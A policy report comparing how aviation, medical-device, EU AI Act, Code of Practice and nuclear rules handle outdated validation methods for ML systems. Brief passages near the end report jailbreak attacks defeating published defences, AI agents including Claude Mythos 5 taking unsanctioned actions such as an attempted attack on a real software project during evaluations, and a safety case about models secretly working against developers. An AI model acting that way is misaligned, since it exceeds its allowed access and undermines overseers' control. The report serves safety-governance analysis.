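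The rule means manufacturers don't have to redesign products that were acceptable when they entered the market, and certifiers don't have to retest everything they have approved. This is reasonable for a household appliance that wears out and whose design rarely changes. It is less reasonable if the new tests were added because the old ones missed a serious hazard, since the older product has that hazard too.

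### The changed product rule for aircraft

Aviation has the most developed version of this approach, partly because aircraft designs last so long. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design by issuing a type certificate, which records the requirements the design met. A manufacturer that later wants to lengthen the fuselage or replace the engines can apply to change the certificate instead of starting again.

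In 2000, the FAA tightened the rules for changes to approved products. It explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* that manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to approved designs. In a 2013 notice with the same title, it added that incremental approvals had added up to significant differences from the original product. The FAA also clarified there that the applicant has to evaluate the change and its effects, but does not have to certify the entire product again.

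The current text, in eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the online edition of the federal rules, starts from a strict position. The change, and every area it affects, must comply with the requirements in force on the date of the application. The applicant may use an earlier version of a requirement if

- the FAA finds that the change is not significant
- the area in question is not affected by the change
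- compliance with the latest version would not contribute materially to safety
- compliance would be impractical

An applicant who qualifies still cannot go back further than the version recorded in the original certificate.

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it are no longer valid. The FAA considers any other change together with all previous relevant design changes and all related revisions to the requirements. An applicant therefore cannot avoid the latest requirements by splitting a large redesign into small ones.

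The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) describes one way to apply the rule. The applicant identifies the baseline design and the proposed changes, then checks that the changes are not "substantial", meaning so extensive that the product needs a new type certificate. Unless it adopts the latest requirements for everything, the applicant then sorts the changes into related groups and assesses whether each group is significant. Minor changes automatically count as not significant. For each significant group, the applicant considers whether applying the latest requirements would materially improve safety and be practical. The applicant proposes the classification, but the FAA decides whether it is right.

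The FAA lets applicants use relevant service experience to argue that a newer requirement would add little. A developer of an ML component could make a similar argument. If a detector had worked in real fog for five years, and the developer had reliable records of its misses, a new test with artificial fog might not add much. A good overall record would not be enough without records from fog as thick as the new test covers.

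An application to change the certificate of a large transport aircraft lasts five years, and one for most other products lasts three. If the FAA has not approved the change by then, the applicant needs a new application date, which usually brings newer requirements. This prevents a company from locking in older requirements by applying long before its design is ready. If the requirements in force do not adequately cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it. Neural networks would be obvious candidates. The exceptions also do not remove the safety improvements that part 26 requires for large transport aircraft.

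The Changed Product Rule helps airlines and manufacturers by letting an aircraft evolve without complete recertification, and it protects passengers by applying newer requirements to important changes. How to balance these benefits is still disputed. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Congress passed a law in 2020 that led the FAA to reconsider the rule. The FAA set up the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee for this purpose in 2024, and the committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) recommended several clarifications.

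The committee wants the FAA to decide whether a change is significant by looking only at what the manufacturer has done to the design, and no longer at revisions to the requirements. This would make the classification easier to predict. A small change to an aircraft would also remain "not significant" even if the requirements had changed enormously since the aircraft was certified. If another industry copied this rule for ML, a complete overhaul of the accepted validation methods for pedestrian detectors would not affect whether a detector's next retraining counted as significant.

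The committee also recommends defining "assumptions used for certification" in terms of a product's key characteristics. Under the present wording, somebody could argue that confidence in a particular test was an assumption, and that losing that confidence made the next change significant. The proposed definition would make that argument much harder. The rule had not changed by August 2026.

### Airborne software under older versions of DO-178

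The changed product rule concerns legal requirements, and the FAA treats accepted methods separately. The FAA's software guidance is the closest existing precedent for a safety case that relies on an old list of methods. DO-178, the industry standard for airborne software, was published in 1982 and revised as DO-178A in 1985, DO-178B in 1992 and DO-178C in December 2011, so an aircraft may contain software approved under any of the four versions.

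FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) gives a procedure for reusing this older software. The developer first reviews the software's service record. If there were safety-related difficulties, or if open problem reports could affect safety in the new installation, the developer has to plan how to resolve them. The developer also has to correct any deficiencies in the process that produced the software.

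The developer then checks whether the software was approved at a high enough level. DO-178B and DO-178C use the same levels, from A for the most critical software to D, but earlier versions used other scales. The FAA provides a table for converting them. For example, software approved at Level 2 under DO-178A is acceptable where an aircraft now needs Level B, C or D, but not where it needs Level A. If the level is too low, the developer has to upgrade the software and the processes used to produce it.

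If the software passes both checks and needs no modification, its original approval can support its use in the new system. A program approved in 1995 can therefore go into a new aircraft based on that approval.

If the software does need modification, the developer carries out a change impact analysis to determine what the changes affect and what to verify again. The developer may make the changes under the old version of DO-178 if it meets three conditions. First, it must have maintained the original plans, processes and development environment, and still be able to use them. Second, if it uses model-based development, object-oriented technology or formal methods, the FAA must have accepted its processes for them on an earlier project. Third, it must not claim that the software satisfies DO-178C. A developer that fails any of these conditions must update all its processes to DO-178C before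 making the changes.

The FAA also lets companies develop new software with processes based on DO-178B, under stricter conditions. The company must have used the processes on certified software at least as critical as the new software, must not have changed them significantly, and must know of no deficiencies in them. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* sets matching conditions for Europe.

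This arrangement lets teams keep using processes they know. A team that has used one process for twenty years knows its weak points, and forcing it to switch could introduce mistakes. The arrangement also prevents anyone from presenting work done to the 1992 text as if it met the 2011 one. An ML developer could adopt it immediately by recording which edition each piece of evidence satisfied and changing the edition number only after redoing the work.

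The condition about process deficiencies does not cover every discredited method. For new software, the FAA means deficiencies that leave an objective of DO-178B unsatisfied. If an early ML standard had set a neuron-coverage figure as an objective, a developer that reached it would have no deficiency by that definition, even after researchers had discredited the measure, and could keep using the process for new products.

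The guidance is less lenient about verification tools when a developer wants to claim equivalence to DO-178C. The developer then has to sort its old tools by the new qualification levels. A verification tool that needs only TQL-5, the lowest level, can keep its DO-178B qualification process, but one that needs TQL-4 has to go through qualification again. An ML developer could similarly set stricter requirements for a fog simulator when its results replace tests in real fog than when they only supplement them.

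### Medical devices and approved plans for change

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of recognised standards, which manufacturers can cite when they ask it to authorise a device. When the FDA recognises a new edition, it usually sets a date after which it will no longer accept declarations of conformity to the old one. The date applies to new submissions, so an already authorised device keeps its authorisation when the date passes. If the manufacturer later changes the device enough to need another submission, the current list applies to that submission.

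On its own, this would be awkward for manufacturers that want to retrain a diagnostic model every year, because each update might need a new submission. In December 2022, Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one.

The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan should contain a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for carrying them out and an assessment of their impact. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. For example, the maker of a program that detects fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it with images from new models of scanner. Under the protocol, the maker might have to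 test the new version on 2,000 images that the developers have never seen, and release it only if it finds at least as many fractures as the old one without more false alarms.

This is the only arrangement here in which the regulator approves the validation method for future versions in advance. That solves the problem of frequent retraining, but it makes the method difficult to change. Under the guidance, a manufacturer generally needs a new marketing submission to modify an authorised plan. So the maker of the fracture detector can retrain its model as often as the plan allows, but if it discovers a better test than the one in its protocol, it cannot simply replace the test.

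This restriction prevents a manufacturer from seeing the results and then looking for a test that the new model passes. But it also applies when the manufacturer wants a stricter test. If researchers found that near-copies of the 2,000 test images were common in public training data, the manufacturer could keep releasing updates using a test it no longer trusted and still comply with its plan.

A manufacturer can still run further tests and hold back an update that fails them, because nothing in a plan of this kind prevents it. It can start using the stronger test immediately and formally add it to the plan in its next submission. A careful manufacturer might also write the protocol to specify what a test must establish, such as independence from the training data, and how to recheck this before every update. Whether the FDA would accept such wording would depend on whether the agency could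 still tell in advance how the manufacturer would judge a new version.

### The EU AI Act and systems already on the market

The EU's AI Act places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already need an independent assessment under EU law, including many medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements, partly because the supporting standards were late. They will apply to the first group from 2 December 2027 and to the second from 2 August 2028.

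A system already on the market by the relevant date is outside the requirements unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment clarifies that this protection covers a type and model, not just individual units. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a fracture detector in July 2028, it can sell further units of the same model in 2033 without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, as long as the design has not changed. Under EU product law, the rules more commonly depend on the date each unit enters the market. The AI Act's approach spares manufacturers from making two versions of the same product, but it also gives them a reason to launch shortly before the deadline.

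Providers of systems intended for public authorities, and the authorities that use them, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems have not changed. The amendment allows much less time for marking synthetic content. Companies that had put systems generating synthetic images, text, audio or video on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output as artificial. Legislators evidently thought that companies could meet this duty quickly for existing systems, while high-risk requirements can mean redoing the documentation, data work and testing of an entire product.

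It is unclear when retraining ends the protection. The original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly one that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Providers of newer systems can describe future retraining in that assessment, much as they can in the American plans. A system launched before the deadline never had an assessment under the Act in which its provider could plan for retraining. Whether a retrained version loses its protection would then depend on whether retraining affected compliance with requirements that the system never had to meet. A regulator might reasonably look at changes in performance or purpose instead, but a provider cannot be sure of this.

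Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery. The EU will put corresponding requirements into the laws for those products. For machinery, the European Commission has to add them in time to apply by 2 August 2028. The Act's protection for existing systems deals with when its requirements first apply, so it does not settle what happens to a system approved in 2029 when a committee replaces a supporting standard in 2032.

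### What happens when the product is a learned model

To make the differences between these rules easier to see, the table applies them to a car's pedestrian detector, although none of them was written for one. It compares a detector that its developer never retrains with one retrained every month.

| Rule | Never retrained | Retrained every month |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Old edition counts for a reasonable period | Same |
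| UL 867 certification notice | Old text counts indefinitely | New text applies at the first retraining after the effective date, if retraining is a modification |
| Changed product rule | Original requirements remain | Original requirements remain while the regulator finds the changes not significant |
| DO-178 guidance | Original approval remains | Old version remains usable if the developer has maintained its processes |
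| US change control plan | Original authorisation remains | Approved protocol applies to every change within the plan |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Exempt, or until August 2030 if intended for public authorities | Exempt until a significant design change |

Under a strict modification rule, a developer that retrains its model monthly would have to meet the new edition within a month of the effective date, even if it had expected to keep its old evidence for years. The developer has to repeat its tests after each retraining anyway, so the additional work is mainly setting up the new method once.

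The rule is more harmful when it discourages a useful repair. Suppose field reports show that the detector often misses people in wheelchairs, and retraining would fix this in two weeks. If retraining makes a new edition apply, and meeting it takes six months, the developer has a reason to postpone the repair or look for a workaround that does not count as a modification. In the meantime, the cars on the road keep the defect. The FAA's exceptions reduce this problem for aircraft, because a manufacturer that improves one part does not necessarily have to update the rest.

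That solution depends on separating the affected areas from the unaffected ones, which is much harder with a neural network. Fitting a new seat does not change an aircraft's wing, but retraining a detector on pictures of wheelchairs can alter any of its weights and may make it slightly worse at recognising children in the rain. The developer can compare the old and new versions on the same photographs, but matching results would not prove that the two behave identically elsewhere. To use an exception for unaffected areas, the developer would therefore need evidence from a validation method, possibly the one that the new edition has called into question.

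If regulators instead ignore small changes, they may overlook a large one that builds up gradually. Suppose each monthly retraining raises the share of pedestrians that the detector misses in fog by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody would call a single increase significant, but after four years the share would be 4.8 points higher. The changed product rule addresses this by requiring that earlier design changes be considered together with the latest one. An ML developer can do the same by comparing every new version with both the one it replaces and the last one an assessor approved.

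The detector that never changes has the opposite problem, because under most of these rules its original evidence could remain acceptable for the car's whole life. That may be 15 years, even if researchers discredited the main robustness test in the second. An unmodified wing also keeps its old approval, but engineers understand wings from physics and decades of experience with how they fail, whereas most of what is known about a neural network's behavior may come from the tests.

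The AI Act's clause for public authorities avoids part of this problem by combining the two triggers. If M is the date of the first significant change and D is a final deadline, the new requirements apply from

min(M, D)

so a developer that changes nothing still has to comply by D, which is 2 August 2030 in this case. Other rules could adopt the same formula for new editions. D would need to depend on the reason for the new edition, with a short period for a discredited method and a long one for reorganised clauses, and committees would have to state that reason.

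Even this formula takes effect only after a committee has acted. A condition about known deficiencies, like the one in the FAA's software guidance, could apply sooner if regulators judged deficiencies against current knowledge as well as the old text's objectives. Once there was good evidence against a particular test, the developer could no longer rely on the old edition for that test but could keep the rest of its approval. Assessors would have to decide how much evidence is enough, which is harder than checking a date.

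## When does a duty to follow the state of the art require new methods?

Under most transition rules, a developer that doesn't modify its product can keep its original evidence for as long as the product stays in service. Some laws also impose a duty to keep up with the "state of the art" and act when it has changed enough. This duty can affect an unmodified system, sometimes before any committee has published a new edition of a standard. How much it requires depends partly on the meaning of "state of the art", which European rules use in two quite different senses.

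### Good practice or the research frontier?

European product law usually refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) collected several definitions in its *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024). ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, defines it as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". It covers what people currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution.

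On this definition, a paper describing a better fog test may change the state of the art only after other groups have reproduced the result and developers have begun to rely on the test. Negative findings also take time to gain acceptance. In 2018, a developer could still reasonably have cited neuron coverage as a promising measure. After the experiments of 2019, 2020 and 2022, a developer would have had trouble presenting a high score as generally accepted evidence of sufficient testing.

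MDCG notes that the law does not define "state of the art" and that the available definitions are useful but not binding. In practice, people commonly treat the latest editions of standards as reflecting the state of the art, even if the EU has not formally recognised them. This works well for electrical insulation, where the latest edition contains the tests, but much less well for ML, where the latest editions contain very few methods. An ML developer therefore has to use official guidance, published research and the evidence behind comparable products to argue what is generally accepted.

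The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses "state of the art" in almost the opposite sense from medical device engineers. The Code covers models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Its glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's online *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The Code uses "best practice" for the methods that companies building the most advanced models accept as the best at the time, which is closer to what a medical device engineer means by state of the art.

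The same test could therefore be state of the art for a chatbot the month it is published, but not for a fracture detector until years later. Each definition has a drawback. A developer that followed the research frontier in 2017 might have adopted neuron coverage and had to abandon it within a few years. One that waited for general acceptance would have avoided this, but might also have kept using weak robustness tests after researchers had shown how to break them.

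### When the assessor has to notice

Before selling some products in the EU or Britain, a manufacturer has an independent body examine a representative design, called a type. If the design meets the legal requirements, the body issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can then produce units that match it. The EU calls this EU-type examination. Britain's electromagnetic compatibility regulations, which took their wording from EU law, describe the procedure in the schedule *Applicable conformity assessment procedures*.

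After issuing the certificate, the assessor must follow developments in the state of the art and watch for any that suggest the approved type "may no longer comply" with the requirements. It must decide whether these developments need further investigation and, if so, inform the manufacturer. EU legislators use the same clause as a template in many other product laws.

The threshold is low, because the assessor must consider the matter whenever there is an indication that the type *may* not comply. If researchers showed that an image-recognition test routinely passes defective models, an assessor that had relied on the test would, on a natural reading of the clause, have to decide whether to investigate, even though the approved product had not changed.

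An assessor is well placed to do this because it sees many manufacturers' products. If it learns that a fog test is unsound, it can check all the certificates that relied on the test, whereas each manufacturer knows only about its own. But the clause contains no deadline, and outsiders would rarely find out if an assessor had stopped reading the research. Manufacturers also choose and pay their assessors, so an assessor that often reopens old certificates risks losing customers to less strict ones.

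The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, which a new regulation will replace in January 2027, reduces this problem by giving both parties a role. The manufacturer has a continuing responsibility to ensure that the machine meets the state of the art. It must also ask the notified body to review the certificate every five years, even if neither party has noticed a change. The body renews the certificate only if it is still valid given the state of the art.

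### Medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, requires more of the manufacturer. Article 10 requires manufacturers to take changes in harmonised standards into account "in a timely manner", but sets no specific deadline. The duty covers the standards that the manufacturer used to declare conformity, so it has little effect on an ML component whose developer had to choose their own validation methods.

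ISO 14971 covers more. A manufacturer that follows it collects information about the device after release, including information about the state of the art, and reviews whether any of it is relevant to safety. The review has to consider whether

- there are hazards that the manufacturer had not recognised
- a risk is no longer acceptable
- the remaining risk as a whole still compares well with the device's benefits
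- the generally acknowledged state of the art has changed

If the information is relevant to safety, the manufacturer reviews its risk file and decides whether to reassess the risks. It also considers whether devices already in use need attention.

If copies of the fracture detector's 2,000 test X-rays turn up in public training data, the duty in Article 10 does not apply, because no standard has changed. But the maker estimated the risk of a missed fracture from that test, so under ISO 14971 it should check whether the estimate still holds. If it finds that it never used the affected data, it can record this and do nothing more. If it finds 300 copies in its training data, it needs new images and a new estimate.

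The MDR, as adopted in 2017, also limits certificates to five years. For a renewal, the notified body must require the manufacturer to summarise what has changed since the last approval, including new standards and new scientific knowledge. Annex VII lists "changes in test methods" as an example, so the manufacturer must report a better test even if the device and the standards have not changed.

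The latest edition of a harmonised standard may not be the one that gives a manufacturer a presumption of conformity, because the EU must first cite an edition in its Official Journal, and citation can come well after publication. MDCG describes a 2017 case, *Global Garden Products*, in which the EU's General Court ruled that a machinery manufacturer could keep relying on a cited standard for the presumption until the Commission explicitly repealed the citation, even if a new standard had replaced it. The Commission now includes repeal provisions when it cites standards under new laws that replace old ones.

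Until the Commission cites the new edition, a manufacturer may have a presumption of conformity from the old edition while the new one represents the state of the art. Following the new edition does not yet create a presumption, so the manufacturer also needs other evidence that the device meets the law. The safest course is to keep the old edition for the presumption, compare the two texts, and explain why the device is still acceptable wherever the new edition is stricter.

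### The dispute over retesting

The 1993 Medical Device Directive, then in force, required a device's design to conform to safety principles, taking account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. Between 2012 and 2014, manufacturers and notified bodies disagreed about whether "taking account" meant complying with the latest standard.

Ramaley (2013) reports in *European Commission Addresses Notified Body Abuse* that some notified bodies insisted that devices conform to the latest technical standards. Manufacturers paid tens of thousands of dollars to retest products because they risked losing the CE mark that let them sell in Europe. After industry complained, the Commission investigated and rebuked the practice of recording a legal nonconformity merely because a company had not applied the latest voluntary standard.

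Quality Digest's *Is Your Medical Device 'State of the Art?'* (2014) described manufacturers who had retested certified products unnecessarily, although the Commission had frequently told notified bodies that their interpretation was wrong. Its example was the third edition of IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment. It stressed that most of the devices had perfect safety records.

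Both articles take the manufacturers' side, and Ramaley worked for one, the equipment maker Aseptico. The notified bodies had arguments too. The previous edition of IEC 60601-1 stopped giving a presumption of conformity in Europe in June 2012, so a manufacturer with only the old test report needed another way to show that its device met the law. The third edition also made risk management part of the standard, and old test results could not show that a company had done this. A clean safety record is weak evidence if a few thousand devices are in use and the hazard is rare, because most dangerous designs would have one too.

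The notified bodies were also under pressure to be stricter. In 2010, French authorities had found that the company PIP was filling breast implants with unapproved silicone, and critics blamed its notified body for missing the fraud. An assessor who approved old evidence and turned out to be wrong could expect much more criticism than one who demanded an unnecessary test.

Current MDCG guidance states that notified bodies cannot impose a particular standard, even by appealing to the state of the art. It cites the 2023 *Orona* judgment, which confirms that a manufacturer may choose an equivalent alternative to a harmonised standard. The judges also observed that harmonised standards represent the state of the art but should not automatically be treated as such, because this depends on their contents.

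But the notified bodies were right that a new edition matters. Under the MDR, they must consider harmonised standards even if the manufacturer does not claim to follow them. *Standards and the state of the art*, an article on BSI's compliance blog, concludes that manufacturers should know and consider the latest version of a relevant standard, and be able to show how they took the state of the art into account. It also recommends asking the notified body in advance how it will review this.

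Suppose a new edition of a standard includes a test of an ML detector on X-rays from three hospitals that contributed no training data. The notified body cannot insist on that test. But the law requires the device to perform as intended wherever the manufacturer sells it, so the notified body can object if there is no evidence that the detector works in unfamiliar hospitals. The manufacturer could answer with two years of reliable records from 40 hospitals. If it has neither the test results nor the records, the objection is based on the law rather than the standard, though the two may be hard to distinguish in practice.

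### The update rule for general-purpose AI

The most explicit rule on validation methods is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that xAI signed only the safety chapter and that Meta had not signed by July 2026. Even if they do not sign, developers of the most advanced models have a related duty under Article 55 of the Act to evaluate those models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art".

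The safety chapter covers systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon. Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report must contain a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It therefore resembles a safety case with some of its defeaters listed in advance.

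Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the text gives five examples of such grounds: one of the foreseeable conditions has occurred, the model has changed, people are using it differently, there have been incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one, and developments have cast doubt on earlier evaluations. Those developments include ones that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods".

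It is not entirely clear how the fifth example relates to the general test. Read literally, the example makes a material improvement in methods a reason to update in itself. A signatory could argue that a better test undermines its justification only if there is reason to expect a different result. The Code's rule of interpretation favours the literal reading, because signatories agree to read every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Since the Code defines state of the art as the research frontier, one strong paper could be enough to require an update.

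The 2025 study in which stronger attacks beat most of twelve published jailbreak defences shows how this might work. Suppose a signatory's report relies on a safeguard that blocked nearly every attack in the signatory's tests, which used the older, weaker attacks. The signatory would have to repeat the risk assessment, though the Code lets it keep the parts that are still appropriate. For example, it could reuse its analysis of what the model knows about pathogens, but not its estimate of how often the safeguard fails. If the risk turned out to be unacceptable, it would have to strengthen the safeguards and assess the model again.

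The signatory must complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it. The drafters give no figure for this period, but in an appendix they consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so an update that needs new tests will probably take more than a month. If the signatory's own deliberate change to a model makes the update necessary, the signatory must finish the update before releasing the change. It must give the AI Office the new report within five business days of approving it internally, although the Office can allow up to 15 if the signatory is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.

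There is also a fixed interval. For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must send an updated report at least every six months, unless

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools or other resources have not changed since the last report
- the signatory will release a more capable model within a month
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk identified

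The first exception weakens the rule when methods change. If a model stays the same for a year while the tests improve greatly, the six-month interval never applies, so an update depends on the signatory noticing the improvement and judging it material. The same is true for older models that are no longer among the company's most capable.

The third exception can extend the effects of a discredited test to other models. A company may have done a reduced assessment of one model because it was no riskier than a reference model that had passed a full assessment. If a better test shows that the reference model's risks may not be acceptable, that model can no longer serve as a reference. The company then has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

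*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) also requires signatories to review their general risk-management framework every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt it, and any update must keep the framework at least state of the art. This partly makes up for the first exception, because a company that reviews its testing methods once a year should come across better ones. But the review covers the company's procedures, so the company could adopt a better test for future models without applying it to those it has already released.

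*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to assessing every six months whether companies' frameworks were adequate and being followed. It argued that these assessments were not based on risk and would divert safety engineers into redundant paperwork. It also called for Model Reports to be updated only after major shifts in a model's risk profile. The final Code has an annual framework assessment but keeps the six-month rule for Model Reports, with exceptions.

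Somebody in the company has to notice that methods have improved. The Code separates the managers who own a risk from those who monitor how the company handles it. Under the arrangement it presumes to be adequate, the executive in charge of monitoring must not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) provided a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities. The monitoring team seems best placed to track new evaluation methods, since a product team has more to lose from reopening a report.

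### What has happened since enforcement began

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. The maximum fine for companies that provide these models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

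Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release among the subjects. These requests are a preliminary step, and it is hard to find a public example of the AI Office enforcing the update rule or of a signatory revising a report because tests had improved.

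Such examples may exist unpublished, since companies send full Model Reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) mentions model reporting and ongoing updates as parts of the company's governance framework but does not explain what OpenAI would consider a material improvement in a test. At a meeting of the Code's signatories in July, the AI Office discussed how data on real-world use could complement evaluations done before release (CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*).

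Other parts of the rule have already become relevant in practice. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes cybersecurity evaluations that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in late July, in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, including an attempted attack on a real software project. This looks like at least a near miss, and because the Code also counts incidents involving similar models, Anthropic's competitors would have to consider whether it undermines their reports too.

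The word "material" leaves signatories much discretion. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out that the AI Act and the Code often use terms such as "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining when a company must re-evaluate a model. They also examined public information from nine companies that offer models online. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none let outsiders verify that the model in service was the one the company evaluated. An outside researcher with a better test could therefore find a failure but be unable to prove that it contradicts a particular report.

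Abraham and Bucknall propose clearer triggers, based on a model's capabilities, drift in its behaviour and changes to components such as safety filters. All three concern the system, so a better test applied to an unchanged model would not activate any of them. Their proposal would need a fourth trigger to cover changes of method.

### Periodic review of nuclear plants

Many nuclear regulators require operators to reassess the whole plant at fixed intervals, usually every ten years, even if the plant has not changed. The reassessment therefore does not depend on anyone noticing a particular change. The EU's Nuclear Safety Directive sets a maximum interval of ten years. The operator must check that the plant still matches its design basis and look for improvements in light of ageing, operating experience, recent research and developments in international standards.

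The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to these reviews divides the work into 14 areas, including the plant's design, the condition of its equipment, its safety analyses and lessons from other plants. In each area, the operator compares the plant with current standards and practice and records any shortcomings. It then considers the shortcomings together, because several minor ones may combine into a serious weakness. The operator proposes improvements and a schedule, and the regulator decides whether the plant may continue operating and on what conditions.

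An old plant reviewed against current standards does not have to meet all of them. The operator has to make the improvements that are reasonable and practicable, and justify not making the others. The test of what is reasonable and practicable is most developed in British safety law. When France's regulator set conditions in 2021 for running 32 reactors beyond 40 years, it used the safety goals of the newest French design as a reference. It required many improvements but did not require the old reactors to become equivalent to new ones.

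Periodic review has the advantage of re-examining a safety case's analysis methods as well as the plant's hardware. If engineers in the 1980s estimated the force of an earthquake with a method that seismologists have since replaced, reviewers should find this at the next review, even if the plant has had no problems and the operator has not changed it.

Ten years is a long time between reviews, and reviewers usually set a cut-off date after which they do not consider new standards, so that they can finish. Regulators therefore also act between reviews. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, European governments had their nuclear plants reassessed for earthquakes, floods and loss of power within about a year. An operator that finds an urgent problem during a review also has to deal with it immediately.

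### How the duties compare

| Rule | Who must notice | What triggers action | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-type examination | Assessor | A change in the state of the art suggesting that the type may no longer comply | Not stated |
| Machinery Directive | Manufacturer and notified body | A change in the state of the art, or five years passing | Review at least every five years |
| MDR and ISO 14971 | Manufacturer, with a check by the notified body at renewal | A change in a standard used to declare conformity, or new information relevant to safety | "Timely"; certificate lasts up to five years |
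| Code of Practice | Signatory | Reasonable grounds to believe that the justification is materially undermined | "Reasonable"; six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Nuclear periodic review | Operator, under the regulator's supervision | Time passing | Usually ten years; urgent problems immediately |

Rules that make the developer responsible for noticing changes in the state of the art also give it a reason not to look, because it pays for any work its findings require. An assessor has less to lose from looking and sees more products, but knows less about each one than its developer does. The Machinery Directive and the MDR reduce the problem by having the assessor check the developer's account at regular intervals, while the Code leaves most of the checking to the AI Office, which has to supervise every provider of a general-purpose model.

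An event can trigger action quickly, but only if somebody recognises it. Reviews at fixed intervals catch changes that everybody missed or preferred not to mention, as well as gradual ones, such as a dozen papers that each slightly weaken confidence in a test. Some of these reviews will find nothing, which was the industry's complaint about the six-month rule. A combination of the two seems best for ML, with the interval depending on how fast the methods change. Neuron coverage went from proposal to serious doubt in two years, so a ten-year interval would have been far too long for it.

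The Code combines the two but suspends the six-month interval for unchanged models, whose evidence a signatory is least likely to look at again. The nuclear rules apply the interval to unchanged plants as well. The Code's drafters could do the same without much extra paperwork by allowing a short report for an unchanged model. The signatory would list the important new evaluation methods since the last report and explain why each one does or does not call for another test.

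## How should a developer decide whether and when to adopt a new method?

Most of the legal duties require the developer to act in a "timely" manner or within a "reasonable" period, and leave the developer to decide what that means for a particular product. No standards body appears to have published a procedure for this. The procedure below draws on British safety law, UL 4600's rules on monitoring products in service and some elementary statistics, and has no official standing.

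1. Check whether a law, standard or certificate sets a deadline.
2. Ask whether the change casts doubt on a claim that matters for safety.
3. Run the new method on a sample.
4. Estimate what the old evidence can no longer exclude.
5. Update now, restrict use in the meantime, update at the next release, or record why no action is necessary.

### Deadlines, doubts and a sample

A binding deadline sets the latest date for a change, but an earlier date may be better. A developer with 18 months to comply may have a doubt about its safety case serious enough to act on this week. The developer should also check whether its response needs permission, since a regulator may have to approve a retrained model or a new test protocol.

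Next, the developer traces the change through the safety case and asks what could happen if each affected claim were false. This goes faster if the developer decided in advance what would trigger a reassessment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that an AI model was incapable of secretly working against its developers. It recommends that a safety case state the limits within which it holds and the conditions that trigger a reassessment, such as model updates, jumps in capability, wider deployment and new information about threats. A developer could add better test methods to that list.

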